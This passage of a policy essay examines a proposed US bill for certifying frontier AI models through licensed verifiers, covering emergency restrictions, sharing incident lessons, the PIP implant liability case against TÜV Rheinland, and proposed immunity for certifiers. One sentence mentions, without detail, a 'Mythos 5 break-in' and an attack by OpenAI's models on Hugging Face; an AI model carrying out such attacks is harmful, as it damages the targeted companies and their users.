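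A Secretary might also hesitate to shut down a valuable American product, or act too readily against a company the administration disliked. The government has already restricted models. Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted in June against Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flies Staff To Washington To Patch Up White House Dispute* (2026), the models went offline and the company sent senior technical staff to negotiate. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers hearings and deadlines, but officials could presumably still act on other grounds.

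### Getting the lesson to other developers

The bill does less to spread what an IVO learns. A developer would have to publish a redacted version of each regular assessment report within 30 days, but the U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't require this for supplemental reports. A favorable report could therefore stay on a developer's website for months after the IVO had told the government that the report was wrong. The bill would also exempt assessments from freedom-of-information requests.

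Other developers' IVOs would have no right to see the supplemental report either. The government could use it to update the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which it would have to review every year. But if every developer trains its models in a similar way, other models could cause the same harm before the next review. It would be better to send all IVOs a short warning within days, leaving out the developer's name and any details that would help an attacker, and require each IVO to check its own clients.

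Developers may resist a changed standard, particularly if their own models would fail it. Still, they already learn from some incidents without a certifier. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in, and one of its new tests draws on an attack by OpenAI's models against the AI company Hugging Face. This works when companies publish enough for others to copy the test, but no current law requires them to publish that much.

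### What TÜV Rheinland did not have to check

When correction comes too late, injured people may want compensation from the certifier as well as the manufacturer. The French company PIP, for example, sold breast implants fraudulently filled with industrial silicone. When it went out of business in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had its implants and little prospect of recovering money from it. Many sued PIP's German notified body, TÜV Rheinland.

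TÜV Rheinland had examined the design file for the implants, which named an approved medical silicone, and had checked PIP's quality-control procedures. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never tested an implant or examined the business records that would have shown what PIP was buying.

One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008. She sued TÜV Rheinland for about $43,000, according to FDAnews' *European Court to Consider Whether NBs are Liable on Failed Devices*, and sought to hold it liable for any future injuries. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. A court in Frankenthal rejected her claim in 2013 and an appeals court agreed, according to the law firm CMS (2017). Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required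 of a notified body.

The EU court answered in February 2017 that a notified body had to act on signs of trouble but had no general duty to look for them, even in business records such as PIP's invoices. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court considered the purpose of the notified body's role to be protecting patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) questioned whether the ruling had increased uncertainty, because each country has its own rules on fault. Later that year, the German court rejected Schmitt's claim for good.

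TÜV Rheinland won in Germany but eventually lost in France, although it was working under the same European directive. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held the certifier liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 an appeals court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent, 11 years after inspectors had discovered the fraud.

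A duty to act on warning signs suits unforeseen harms well because the signs don't have to fit a predefined category. But a certifier that never checks a company's invoices won't see the warning signs in them, so this duty alone can give certifiers an incentive to inspect less. For AI, the law should also require certifiers to read the developer's incident reports and monitoring logs, where the first signs of a new harm are likely to appear.

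### Immunity for IVOs

The FRONTIER Act would give certifiers much more protection than TÜV Rheinland had. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, not by its carelessness. People who lost only property could not sue it at all.

The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. The wrongdoer must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The negligence that the Paris court found in TÜV Rheinland's case would fall far short of this definition. An IVO that followed the bill and the government's rules and guidance could not meet it. Victims would also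 have no right to obtain the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

The protection covers only the bill's foreseeable catastrophes. After a disaster, an IVO would therefore want to argue that the danger was foreseeable, to gain immunity, while the developer would want to argue that it was not, to defend itself against a negligence claim. If the danger was unforeseeable, or the harm was too small to count as a catastrophe, ordinary law would apply to the IVO. American courts have sometimes let consumers sue certifiers under that law. In 1969, for example, a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had given its seal to the shoes she slipped in.

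The best argument for immunity is that nobody would become an IVO without it. Suppose an IVO makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and faces a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 billion judgment. The expected cost of lawsuits is

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million,

which takes the whole profit. Insurers might refuse to cover a risk they can't estimate, and a small nonprofit such as METR could not absorb the loss. The developer might be bankrupt after a catastrophe, so lawyers would turn to the certifier, as they did with PIP. Judges and juries would also know how the story ended, which makes almost any missed warning look obvious. A frightened certifier might decline to examine the most dangerous models or fill its reports with disclaimers.

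These are good reasons to limit liability, but they don't justify removing nearly all of it. European certifiers have stayed in business without such immunity, although the damages they face are much smaller than those from an AI catastrophe. Lawsuits can also reveal what a certifier saw and ignored, which matters more because the bill keeps so much of the certifier's work confidential. An IVO could still lose its license, but that would not compensate the people harmed.

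Congress could instead make IVOs liable for carelessness up to a fixed amount, say $20 million, and require them to carry insurance for it. At the same 0.1% chance, this would cost an IVO about $20,000 a year on average, which shouldn't deter a serious applicant. But that is too little to persuade a careless IVO to spend $1 million on a better search, unless its insurer required one. And $20 million would cover only a small part of the victims' losses in a catastrophe. The 2005 law that supplied the definition of willful misconduct also set up a fund for people injured by the products it protects. The FRONTIER Act creates no such fund, though Congress could have developers pay for one in proportion to their revenues.
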